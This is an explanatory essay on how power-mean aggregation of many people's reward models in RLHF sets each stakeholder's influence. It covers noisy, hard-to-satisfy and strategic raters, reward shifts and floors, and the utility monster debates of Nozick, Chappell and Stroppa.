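# Hard-to-satisfy, noisy and strategic stakeholders when AI training combines many people's rewards

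## How many people's rewards become one training objective

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has one set of trained behaviours but serves millions of people who want different things from it. Developers shape these behaviours partly by collecting human judgments of the model's answers and training the model to give answers that score well. When the judgments conflict, some rule has to determine how much each person's judgment counts. One proposal in the research literature is to estimate a separate reward for each stakeholder, meaning a person or group whose interests enter the training. The reward is a number for how well the model's behaviour suits that stakeholder. The model then trains on a formula that combines all the rewards.

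Power means are a common family of formulas for combining people's rewards, with one parameter, p. Lowering p gives more weight to the worst-off, so it shifts influence over the model from people with very intense rewards to people whose rewards stay low. Their rewards may stay low because they are hard to please, because of measurement error, or because they understate how satisfied they are.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

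The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model on example conversations until it answers questions reliably. Second, they show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Third, they adjust the first model so that its answers get high numbers. Around the time ChatGPT came out, the usual recipe used about 10,000 example conversations, comparisons on about 100,000 prompts, and another 100,000 prompts for the final step. Later recipes use many more rounds of training.

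People can give finer judgments than simply choosing between two answers. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. But Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to binary labels before fitting the reward model.

The final step treats the model as a policy, that is, as the probability it gives to each possible answer. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

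average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model).

The reference model is a copy saved before this step, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows as the new answer probabilities move away from the old ones. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising a policy too hard for that proxy produces answers that score well but help nobody. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. With a small β, even a slight gap in reward between two answers can shift a lot of probability from one to the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors in combining people's judgments can therefore become large differences in behaviour.

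### What a choice between two answers leaves open

To turn choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of choosing answer A over answer B to the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

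The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every predicted choice the same, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether a person finds all the answers excellent or all of them dreadful. This is harmless for a single reward model, because the same policy has the highest average reward either way, but it matters when someone wants to know which of two people is worse off.

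People's choices don't determine the scale of their rewards, just as they don't determine the zero point. Bradley–Terry estimates the size of a reward gap from how consistently someone chooses. Picking A over B 90% of the time gives a gap of about 2.2, while picking A 60% of the time gives about 0.4. The first person may care five times as much, or both may care equally and the second may have labelled carelessly. Halpern and colleagues describe the curve that links reward gaps to choices as encoding the noise in people's comparisons. Bradley–Terry assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. If a stakeholder's true gap is d and their noise is s times the assumed level, the fitted gap is d/s, and the choices alone can't be used to separate d from s.

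Extra data, such as response times, can help estimate how strong one person's preferences are, but not how they compare with another person's. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals because people tend to answer faster when they care more. It ranks comparisons by speed only within one annotator or a similarly uniform group, because some people are quicker than others. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with 61–83% of the data. But even a perfect ranking of this kind fixes a person's rewards only up to a linear transformation, so each person's zero and unit remain undetermined.

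### One pooled reward or several separate ones

Ordinary practice doesn't face this problem because it pools everyone's labels and fits a single reward, which still combines preferences but without stating the rule. Halpern and colleagues set out a result, developed over several decades, that identifies the rule. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The result holds because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the answer that wins more often gets the higher reward. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalize from them, so in practice they match the Borda ranking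 only roughly.

Suppose ten people judge three answers. Six rank A first, then B, then C. The other four rank B first, then C, then A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. Answer B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, an average of 70%, so the pooled reward ranks B first although most people like A best. Suppose instead that the developers first clean the data by taking a majority vote on each pair, as Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do. Fitting then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), and A comes first, so a step that seems to remove noise has changed the winner.

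*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that labelers are often contractors who do not represent the public, so the implicit rule does not even combine society's preferences.

The alternative to pooling is to keep one reward per person or group and combine them explicitly. This requires a record of who gave which label, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that such records are often missing. It also requires enough labels from each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compared methods that model every user individually with one that learns two, three or five representative rewards for the whole population. When feedback was sparse, the few shared rewards could serve users better than the individual ones. Many "stakeholders" in this literature are therefore groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social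 Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) observes that once the separate rewards exist, the developer has to choose the aggregation rule that pooling had left unstated.

### The power mean

For n stakeholders with positive rewards u_1 to u_n, the power mean is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p), with p at most 1.

At p = 1, the formula is the plain average of the rewards, and maximizing it is the utilitarian objective. At p = 0, the formula would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of the rewards), which is called Nash welfare. As p goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest reward, and maximizing that is the max-min objective.

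The table compares a policy that leaves two stakeholders at 0.9 and 0.3 with a policy that gives both of them 0.55.

| Objective | p | Rewards 0.9 and 0.3 | Rewards 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Max-min | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The utilitarian objective favours the unequal policy, and the other two favour the equal one. Each entry can be read as the reward that would be just as good if everyone received it. Under Nash welfare, for example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 are as good as about 0.52 each. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) states that, in general, M_p never rises as p falls. At p = −5, the unequal pair's value is 0.34, close to its lower reward of 0.3.

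Low p therefore means strong inequality aversion. Some authors reverse the scale. Economists' Atkinson parameter is 1 − p, and *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when AI tools should ask users for clarification, likewise puts the utilitarian case at 0, Nash welfare at 1 and max-min at infinity.

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) traces this family to axioms from welfare economics. One of them, the Pigou–Dalton principle, is that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should count as an improvement. Together with more technical axioms, it leaves only sums of powers or logarithms. Two further conditions fix the scale of the result and yield the power mean, with optional weights for stakeholders who should count for more.

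A developer also has to decide whether to average each stakeholder's rewards across answers before applying the formula, or to apply the formula to each answer and then average the results. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One is worth 0.9 to the first stakeholder and 0.1 to the second, and the other has those rewards swapped. Averaging first gives each stakeholder 0.5, so Nash welfare is 0.5. Applying the formula first gives 0.3 for each answer, so the average is 0.3. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends averaging first when a policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate, and applying the formula first when only a single run matters.

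### Positive rewards, floors and shifts

The power mean does not work for negative rewards. At p = 0.5 it requires square roots, and negative numbers have no real square roots. At p = 0 it multiplies the rewards, so two stakeholders at −2 and −3, whose product is 6, score higher than two at 1 and 1, whose product is 1. Bradley–Terry rewards can easily be negative because their zero point is arbitrary, so anyone using a power mean has to make them positive first.

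One way to combine people's rewards is to apply a floor, which replaces every negative reward with zero. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) used a floor in one of its baselines, which performed poorly. Xiong and Singh suspect that the cause was a vanishing gradient. When a stakeholder's reward is below zero, a small improvement doesn't change the objective, so training gets no signal to make it. A floor at zero can therefore keep training from helping the stakeholders who are doing worst.

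The other way is a shift, which adds a constant to every reward. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, add 0.5 to each score. In their theory, Xiong and Singh determine the constant by assuming each reward has a known average under some baseline policy.

Shifting the rewards can change which policy scores highest. If we add 1 to every reward in the table, the unequal policy gives 1.9 and 1.3, with a geometric mean of 1.57, and the equal policy gives 1.55. The unequal policy now has the higher Nash welfare, because of a constant that comparison data cannot reveal. As the shift grows, the objective for every finite p behaves more like the plain sum. Only the utilitarian objective is unaffected, because adding a constant to any one person's rewards raises its value equally for every policy. How to choose a common zero and unit is also disputed, and a later section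 covers it.

### Where such objectives are in use

Projection Optimization applies the weighted power mean directly to a language model. Its target is the set of all reward combinations whose power mean reaches a given level. In each round, it finds the shortest route from the current rewards to that set and uses the route's direction as weights in an ordinary weighted sum, which existing methods can already optimize. Xiong and Singh tested it on LLAMA2-7B using seven rounds. At p = 0.5, with equal weight on harmlessness and helpfulness, the policy ended 0.015 from the target. Two methods built on plain weighted sums ended 0.078 and 0.103 away, and the baseline with the floor ended 1.314 away. At p = minus infinity, they compared it with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that trains for the worst-off group. Projection Optimization's lowest reward was higher on one pair of objectives (0.034 against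 −0.135) and slightly lower on the other (1.097 against 1.146). The rewards in these experiments stand for qualities of an answer, such as harmlessness or humour. The same mathematics applies when the rewards stand for people, but these experiments did not test the method with real stakeholders who disagree.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, do work with groups of people, namely countries and demographic groups in opinion surveys. Each group keeps its data private and returns only its own reward for each of the model's answers. A central server combines the rewards with a relative of the power mean that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

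(1/α) log((1/n) Σ e^(α r_i)).

This formula is the logarithm of a power mean of e^r, with α in place of p. It needs no floor because exponentials are always positive. Adding a constant to everyone's rewards adds the same constant to the result, but adding one to a single group's rewards still matters. Setting α to 0 gives the plain average, and the result approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. APPA replaces the single α with a separate positive weight for each group, larger for groups that have lagged in recent training, so it favors the worst-off groups more through these weights than through the shape of the curve. On models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, it improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28% over plain averaging. In most configurations, it also kept overall alignment higher than training on the minimum did.

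Other recent work uses the same family for related tasks. Ding and colleagues decide whose feedback is worth paying for by applying it, at p = 1 and p = −5, to how accurately the training data represent each person. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses Nash welfare to learn from several users' pairwise choices.

All of these methods are still at the research stage. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the mathematics behind Projection Optimization and says that widely deployed RLHF pipelines do not use it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that some of the work on explicit aggregation rules, including MaxMin-RLHF, is not yet settled practice. No developer appears to have publicly described training a deployed model on a power mean of different people's rewards. This is limited evidence that none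 has done so because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex models have not released full training details.

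## How the inequality parameter sets each stakeholder's influence

Training changes a policy in small steps, many of which help one stakeholder while hurting another. Whether such a step raises the objective depends on how much weight a small gain for one person has relative to a small loss for the other. With a power mean, p and the current rewards determine that relative weight exactly.

### What a small gain is worth

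If stakeholder i's reward rises slightly and everyone else's stays the same, M_p rises at the rate

(1/n) × M_p^(1−p) × u_i^(p−1).

The first two factors are the same for every stakeholder, so a small gain for stakeholder i counts in proportion to u_i^(p−1). This weight is 1 for everyone at p = 1, and at any lower p it shrinks as the stakeholder's reward grows.

The earlier policy leaves two people with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. A small gain for the worse-off person counts 3^(1−p) times as much as the same gain for the other. The two gains therefore count equally at p = 1, but the worse-off person's counts 3 times as much at p = 0, 9 times at p = −1 and 729 times at p = −5. At p = 0, for example, a gain of 0.01 for the worse-off person matches a gain of 0.03 for the other, because raising 0.3 to 0.31 or 0.9 to 0.93 increases the product of the rewards from 0.27 to 0.279.

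*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the Pigou–Dalton principle holds for every p below 1. The weights also determine how much of a transfer to a worse-off person can be lost while the transfer still raises the objective. At p = −5, a small transfer from the person at 0.9 raises the objective as long as the person at 0.3 receives more than 1/729 of what the other loses. Under the max-min objective there is no minimum share, and Cousins shows that some transfer to a worse-off group counts as a gain however inefficient it is. Ratios such as 1/729 depend on the gap between the two people's rewards. If their rewards were equal, their gains would count equally at every p.

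A stakeholder's pull on the policy also depends on how much their reward would respond. Engineers who share out wireless capacity use a rule that makes both parts visible. In *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018), the scheduler serves whichever user has the highest value of

current transmission rate × (data received so far)^(−α),

where α is 1 − p. A user with a poor connection scores low on the first factor and, having received little, high on the second. Which factor dominates depends on p, and the same is true of a person whom a model finds hard to please.

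### Multiplying one person's rewards

If a developer multiplies all of one stakeholder's rewards by c and leaves everyone else's unchanged, each change in that stakeholder's reward becomes c times as large and the weight on it is multiplied by c^(p−1). The stakeholder's influence is therefore multiplied by c^p.

The objective itself gives the same result. For p other than 0, maximizing M_p is equivalent to maximizing Σ u_i^p / p, where dividing by p keeps the problem a maximization when p is negative. Multiplying one person's u_i by c multiplies their term by c^p, which is the same as giving them a weight of c^p. At p = 0, the equivalent sum is Σ log u_i. Rescaling then adds log c for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

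| p | Weight after doubling one person's rewards | Weight after halving them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −5 | 0.03 | 32 |

Inflated rewards therefore increase a stakeholder's influence when p is above 0 and reduce it when p is below 0. Multiplying only Bob's rewards by 10 can change which policy is best at any p except 0, but multiplying everyone's rewards by 10 never does. Every power mean has this second property, which *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (Goel, Hulett and Plaut, 2018) lists as "independence of common scale" among the axioms behind the power-mean family.

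### Ann, Bob and one unit of behaviour

To see what these weights do to a model, suppose that it can answer either in a way that suits Ann or in a way that suits Bob. It divides one unit of behaviour between them, giving stakeholder i a share s_i, and that person's reward is

u_i = k_i × s_i,

where k_i is their conversion rate. Ann's is 1 and Bob's is 0.25, so Bob gets a quarter as much reward from each unit. The shares are long-run frequencies, so the example averages each person's rewards across answers before applying the power mean. Applying it to single answers would not work here for p at or below 0, because each answer leaves somebody at zero and would score zero.

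Moving a little behaviour towards stakeholder i raises their reward k_i times as fast, and each bit of reward counts u_i^(p−1). The pull is therefore

k_i × (k_i s_i)^(p−1) = k_i^p × s_i^(p−1).

At the best split, Ann's and Bob's pulls are equal, since otherwise a small move towards the person with the stronger pull would improve the objective. Setting them equal and solving for the shares gives

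s_i proportional to k_i^(p/(1−p)).

At p = 1 the exponent is undefined, but the total reward, s_Ann + 0.25 × s_Bob, is highest when Ann gets everything. As p goes to minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1 and the shares approach values that make the two rewards equal.

| p | Bob's share | Ann's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
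| −1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| −5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Max-min limit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Because Bob's conversion rate is low, he has no influence on the model's behaviour at the top of the table but most of the influence at the bottom. A person with an enormous conversion rate would have nearly all the influence at the top, which is the utility monster problem.

In *Group-Fair Online Allocation in Continuous Time*, Cayci, Gupta and Eryilmaz (2020) derived the same exponent for a client who divides a fixed amount of working time among groups of freelancers, where k is the reward a group produces per hour. They also simulated a client who had to learn the hourly rates of two groups. The learned shares quickly approached the calculated ones, with all the time going to the more productive group under reward maximization and an equal split at p = 0. Goel and colleagues get the equal split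 from a market in which two people with equal budgets buy a single good. If one of them gets less utility per unit, the equal split maximizes Nash welfare and no other welfare function in the family.

Differences in weight lead to smaller differences in share when p is very negative, and to larger ones when p is close to 1. At p = −5, having a quarter of Ann's conversion rate multiplies Bob's weight by 4^5 = 1,024, but his share is only about 3.2 times hers because each further gain counts for less as his reward rises. Close to p = 1, a further gain counts for almost as much however much a person has already received, so even a modest difference in weight leads to a very unequal split. At p = 0.9, Bob's weight is still 0.29, but his share is about 0.000004.

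### A trait, an error or a lie

The derivation is the same whatever the reason for Bob's conversion rate of 0.25. He may be hard to satisfy, getting less out of good answers than Ann does. He may get just as much but label answers erratically, with four times the noise that Bradley–Terry assumes, so that fitting shrinks his reward gaps to a quarter of their true size. Or he may understate his satisfaction on purpose. In all three cases, the developer enters 0.25 and Bob gets the same share.

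Under the max-min objective, the recorded rewards are 0.20 each. If Bob's recorded rate is an underestimate and his true rate is 1, he actually receives 0.80 and Ann 0.20, so a rule meant to protect the worst-off person has made Ann the worst-off. At p = 0.5, the same underestimate hurts Bob, who receives 0.20 when an accurate measurement would have given him 0.50. Underestimating a person's rate helps them when p is below 0 and hurts them when p is above 0, so a dishonest stakeholder would want to understate their rate in the first case and overstate it in the second.

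*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on how well a developer can learn each party's rewards from comparisons and then maximize utilitarian, Nash or max-min welfare. The paper assumes that nobody answers strategically.

### Added constants

Adding a constant to rewards is harmless at p = 1, but at lower p the weights depend on the ratio between rewards, which the constant changes. Adding 0.5 to rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 cuts the worse-off person's relative weight from 3 to 1.75 at p = 0, from 9 to 3.1 at p = −1, and from 729 to 29 at p = −5.

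The max-min limit is a special case in which adding the same constant to everyone's reward does not change the optimum, because the same person still has the lowest reward. But who has the lowest reward can change if the constant is added to only one person's.

In the running example, a common constant mostly works against Bob:

| p | Bob's share, no constant | Adding 0.1 to both | Adding 0.5 to both |
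|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| −5 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Max-min limit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 0.5 added, Bob's share under Nash welfare is zero, as it is under the utilitarian objective. The result under Nash welfare is unaffected by the unit of each person's rewards only if their zero points stay fixed. Lowering Bob's rewards alone by 0.1 has the opposite effect, raising his share from 0.50 to 0.70 at p = 0 and from 0.80 to 0.88 under max-min. A constant can therefore move the shares more at moderate p, even though it distorts the weights more as p falls.

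Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to make every possible reward positive, and they note that their guarantees hold only for that constant.

The exponential formula that APPA borrows from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) avoids part of this problem. It weights a small gain to person i in proportion to e^(α r_i), so relative weights depend on the difference between two people's rewards and don't change when the same constant is added to everyone's rewards. But the weights now depend on the common unit used to measure rewards, so doubling everyone's rewards has the same effect on the weights as doubling α.

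### Floors that limit the weights

At any p below 1, a person's weight grows without limit as their reward approaches zero. Developers can prevent this by keeping all rewards above some positive minimum. Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to each reward, which has this effect. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new ones lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so no one's reward is more than three times anyone else's. At p = −5, the weight ratio therefore can't exceed 3^6 = 729. Adding 0.1 instead would raise this limit to about 1.8 million, and adding 1 would lower it to 64.

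Researchers in other fields use similar methods. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), which studies whom a policymaker should help first, scales estimated utilities up to a minimum of 1 before computing Nash welfare. At p = 0 each person's weight is 1/u_i, so no weight can exceed 1. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) rescales utilities so that each person's most valuable item is worth 1, then adds a constant of at most 1 to each person's utility. In the original units, the amount added is proportional to the value of that person's most valuable item.

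That proportionality would matter to Bob, because a flat 0.1 is 10% of the most Ann can get but 40% of the most he can get. He therefore looks comparatively well off before the model has done anything for him. With constants of 0.1 for Ann and 0.025 for Bob, Nash welfare would again split the behaviour equally.

A developer can instead leave the rewards alone and require that no one's welfare fall below a set level. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves, for rewards that are linear in an answer's features, that maximizing a weighted sum under this requirement amounts to maximizing a sum with different weights. Only people for whom the requirement is binding get extra weight. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, a small number of them accounted for the loss in average welfare that the requirement caused. Hard-to-satisfy people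 can therefore gain influence through such a requirement even when the developer keeps the utilitarian objective.

### When people share the behaviour

Dividing behaviour between stakeholders is realistic in some applications. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses power means to choose among rules for allocating scarce resources, such as health workers' support. When two priority groups have no members in common, each resource benefits only one of them. A chatbot's answer, however, can please Ann and Bob at once. In that case, the marginal weights and the c^p result still hold, but the share formula does not.

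Suppose the model can also write a compromise answer that gives each person 85% of what an answer written just for them would give. Ann then gets 0.85 and Bob 0.21. For every p from 1 down to about −1.25, the best policy is to give the compromise every time, whereas without the compromise Bob's share rose from 0 to more than two thirds over the same range. Below that, Bob's weight is large enough to justify some answers for him alone, even though each one lowers Ann's reward by 0.85 and raises his by less than 0.04. At the max-min limit, the model writes about 72% of its answers for Bob alone, close to the 80% it wrote for him without the compromise.

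How much the weights matter depends on what people disagree about. In the model of *Algorithmic Impact*, the best policy for a given set of weights picks the option with the higher weighted sum of rewards on each query. Giving Bob more weight changes the outcome only on queries where it changes which option has the higher sum. The paper estimated individual preferences from real choices in four areas. In kidney allocation and food donation, people differed mostly in how strongly they preferred an option, so reweighting them would change few decisions. In trolley problems and chatbot answers, they disagreed about which option was better.

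An experiment with a real language model found no reliable effect of the inequality parameter. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions, and a 70-billion-parameter model drafted 16 statements meant to win the whole group's agreement. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and the system picked one by utilitarian, Nash or max-min welfare. When participants rated the picks, no objective came out ahead on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only statistically significant difference was that the utilitarian picks scored higher than the max-min picks on minimum agreement, the measure max-min is meant to maximize. The paper's partial explanation is that statements with high average agreement also tended to win over dissenters,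 much as the compromise answer serves both Ann and Bob. Prediction errors may also have contributed, since the max-min choice depends on a single person's predicted score.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The share formula also leaves out the penalty that keeps a trained policy near the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the exact solution for an ordinary reward: the probability of each answer is proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). At p = 1, the reward of an answer is the average over stakeholders, which is 0.5 for an answer that suits Ann and 0.125 for one that suits Bob. If the reference model wrote both kinds equally often, Bob's share is

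1 / (1 + e^(0.375/β)).

This gives him 0.41 at β = 1, 0.18 at β = 0.25 and 0.02 at β = 0.1. Without the penalty he would get nothing. The penalty also reduces his share under the max-min objective, to 0.56 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 0.25, but by β = 0.1 he gets the full 0.80.

The penalty pulls the trained model towards whatever the reference model did, which may not be fair. If the reference model had written for Bob only 10% of the time, his share at p = 1 and β = 1 would be 0.07. The penalty also makes the common unit for rewards matter again, because multiplying everyone's rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

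Xiong and Singh subtract the penalty from every reward before combining them in the power mean, which works like adding a negative constant to each reward. If a policy has moved far enough from the reference model to incur a penalty of 0.1, rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 enter the formula as 0.8 and 0.2. At p = −5, this raises the worse-off person's weight from 729 to 4,096 times the other person's.

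## Utility monsters when the objective is close to a plain sum

At p = 1, whoever gets the most reward per unit of behaviour gets all of the behaviour. Nozick makes the best-known objection to this feature of sums in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. Utilitarianism aims for the greatest total well-being, so it seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

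Nozick was arguing for side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person however much others would gain. He brings up the utility monster while discussing the view that animals may be sacrificed for a greater total benefit but people may not. He objects that this view would make animals too subordinate if people always gained more from killing an animal than the animal lost. A utility monster can therefore be a whole class of beings, in this case people.

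Lowering p would not fully answer Nozick. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains that his complaint is usually about compensation, which people get when they suffer now for their own later benefit but not when they suffer for someone else's. Power means allow one person's loss to be traded for another's gain at every p, and p only sets how large the gain must be. Someone persuaded by Nozick's whole argument would want a guaranteed minimum for each stakeholder. But many people find the monster disturbing for a narrower reason, that one individual outweighs everybody else, and p does affect that.

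### One intense stakeholder among a hundred

Suppose 100 stakeholders divide one unit of behaviour. One has a conversion rate of 100 and the other 99 have a rate of 1. The share formula from the Ann and Bob example gives:

| p | Intense stakeholder's share | Their reward | Reward of each other person | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 4.5 | 0.0096 | 5.4 |
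| 0.5 | 50% | 50 | 0.005 | 51 |
| 0.75 | 99.99% | 99.99 | 0.000001 | 99.99 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Most of the change happens between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75. The result is the same if the intense stakeholder is a group making up 1% of a million users, except that the group's members split the share.

When p is close to 1, a utility monster doesn't have to be very unusual. A person with a conversion rate of only 2 gets 84% of the behaviour at p = 0.9 and 99.98% at p = 0.95.

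A utility monster is most dangerous when everyone else is divided, and these figures assume that the other 99 people all want different things. If they all want the same answer, giving it pleases 99 people at once, and the stakeholder with a rate of 100 gets only 1.1% of the behaviour even at p = 0.9. At p = 1 that stakeholder still gets everything, because 100 is more than 99, but two more people who wanted the shared answer would reverse the result.

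The penalty for leaving the reference model also helps limit the intense stakeholder's share. If all 100 people want different things and the reference model served them equally often, that share at p = 1 is 2.6% when β = 1, 35% when β = 0.25 and 99.5% when β = 0.1.

### Whether anyone could gain that much

Derek Parfit replied to Nozick in 1984 that we can't imagine a life good enough to outweigh the misery of billions, which casts doubt on the utility monster example. Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, also finds such a life hard to imagine and adds that making it longer would not help. It seems irrational to give up fifty guaranteed years of good life for a 50% chance of a hundred and a 50% chance of instant death. This suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty, so extending a good life may not produce a utility monster.

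In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa is unconvinced, because it isn't clear why the laws of nature should limit how well a life can go, and because we don't need to picture an amount of happiness to judge that no amount would justify the sacrifice.

Parfit's reply has a more basic weakness when applied to training, because it concerns how well off the monster is. At p = 1, the utilitarian objective, adding a constant to one stakeholder's rewards doesn't change which policy is optimal. Subtracting 1,000 from all of the intense stakeholder's rewards would make them by far the worst-off person, but the optimal policy would still give them everything. A reward model can also output a large number whether or not anybody could be that happy.

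It would help more if the gains stopped at some point. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) sorts monsters by how their utility grows as they receive more goods, and accepts the kind that eventually has enough. One example is a race of giants who benefit twice as much from each pound of food as miniature people do, but who eventually get full. If the stakeholder with a rate of 100 were fully satisfied by 10% of the behaviour, the utilitarian objective would give them that 10% and leave the rest for other people. This seems realistic for someone who cares intensely about one topic that rarely comes up, but less so for someone with strong views about the tone of every answer.

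### A monster that starts from great suffering

Chappell mainly argues that the intuition against the monster reverses when the monster is suffering. Chappell imagines an unkillable, very long-lived being in constant agony and a pile of resources that nobody owns yet. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this "negative utility monster" a year of torture. Giving the monster all the resources seems plausible, even though one individual's interests again outweigh everyone else's.

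Chappell grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious when the resources already belong to people who would die without them, but still defends it. Chappell suggests that our resistance may be a bias towards whoever holds the resources now.

Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's version nevertheless seems so damning. We may fail to imagine unlimited happiness and instead picture a creature that gains only a little from our deaths. Or we may be prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Nozick's monster starts out reasonably well off, so prioritarians would give its gains less weight than those of Chappell's monster, which is the worst-off individual in existence.

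Another case separates priority for the worst off from a wish to spread benefits widely. The monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. Each of ten resources can relieve the monster by two points or anyone else by one. Giving all ten to the monster brings everyone to −200. Giving one to each person leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, which is nine points less relief in total. Some people still prefer the equal split, but Chappell does not, because the monster has both the greater need and the greater capacity to benefit.

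If the prioritarian explanation is right, the thought experiment supports a p somewhat below 1 and gives no reason to ignore intensity. But a developer can't apply the distinction to comparison data, because they don't determine the zero point. A stakeholder with enormous reward gaps might be moving from agony to relief or from contentment to bliss, and the recorded choices would be the same in both cases.

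### Priority can create monsters too

Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, argues that prioritarians also face a version of the utility monster problem. However miserable someone is, another person could be much worse off, for example by living in the same misery for far longer. Pummer calls such extremely badly off people "priority monsters".

The argument begins with a choice between a very large benefit for the person who is currently worst off and a slightly smaller benefit for an imagined person who is much worse off. A utilitarian would choose the larger benefit, but a prioritarian should prefer the smaller one, since priority means giving up a little benefit to help a much needier person. If the same step is repeated enough times, with a smaller benefit and a worse-off person each time, curing a priority monster's mild headache turns out better than sparing another badly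 off person many years of misery. To avoid this conclusion, a prioritarian has to reject one of the steps, though each looks as plausible as the judgments that made priority attractive, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

Whether a power mean has this problem depends on p. At p = 0.5, the objective adds up square roots, so raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else from 0 to 1. Raising someone from 0 to 0.01 counts a tenth as much. Since rewards can't go below zero, the chain of steps eventually ends because no one is badly enough off to continue it. The same is true for any p between 0 and 1.

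Nash welfare has no such protection because it depends on proportional changes in rewards. Raising a reward from 1 to 4 multiplies the product of rewards by 4, but raising one from 0.0001 to 0.0101 multiplies it by 101. At p = 0 and below, any benefit can outweigh any given larger one if its recipient's reward is close enough to zero. Positive floors on rewards prevent this, as they prevent unlimited weights generally.

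### Limiting how much one person can count

Stroppa defends a different remedy. The target is the "Monstrous Conclusion", a version of Nozick's problem in which the number of people can vary: for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Adding up welfare implies this, and so does averaging it. Stroppa avoids it by ranking populations by

Σ g(w_i),

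where w_i is a person's welfare and g rises ever more slowly towards an upper limit. Stroppa calls this asymptotic prioritarianism. The monster's welfare can grow for ever, but its contribution to the total can't pass the limit, so enough ordinary good lives outweigh it.

Assuming that welfare itself has a maximum would also remove the utility monster, but Stroppa finds the arguments for that assumption unconvincing and wants a theory that works whether or not it is true.

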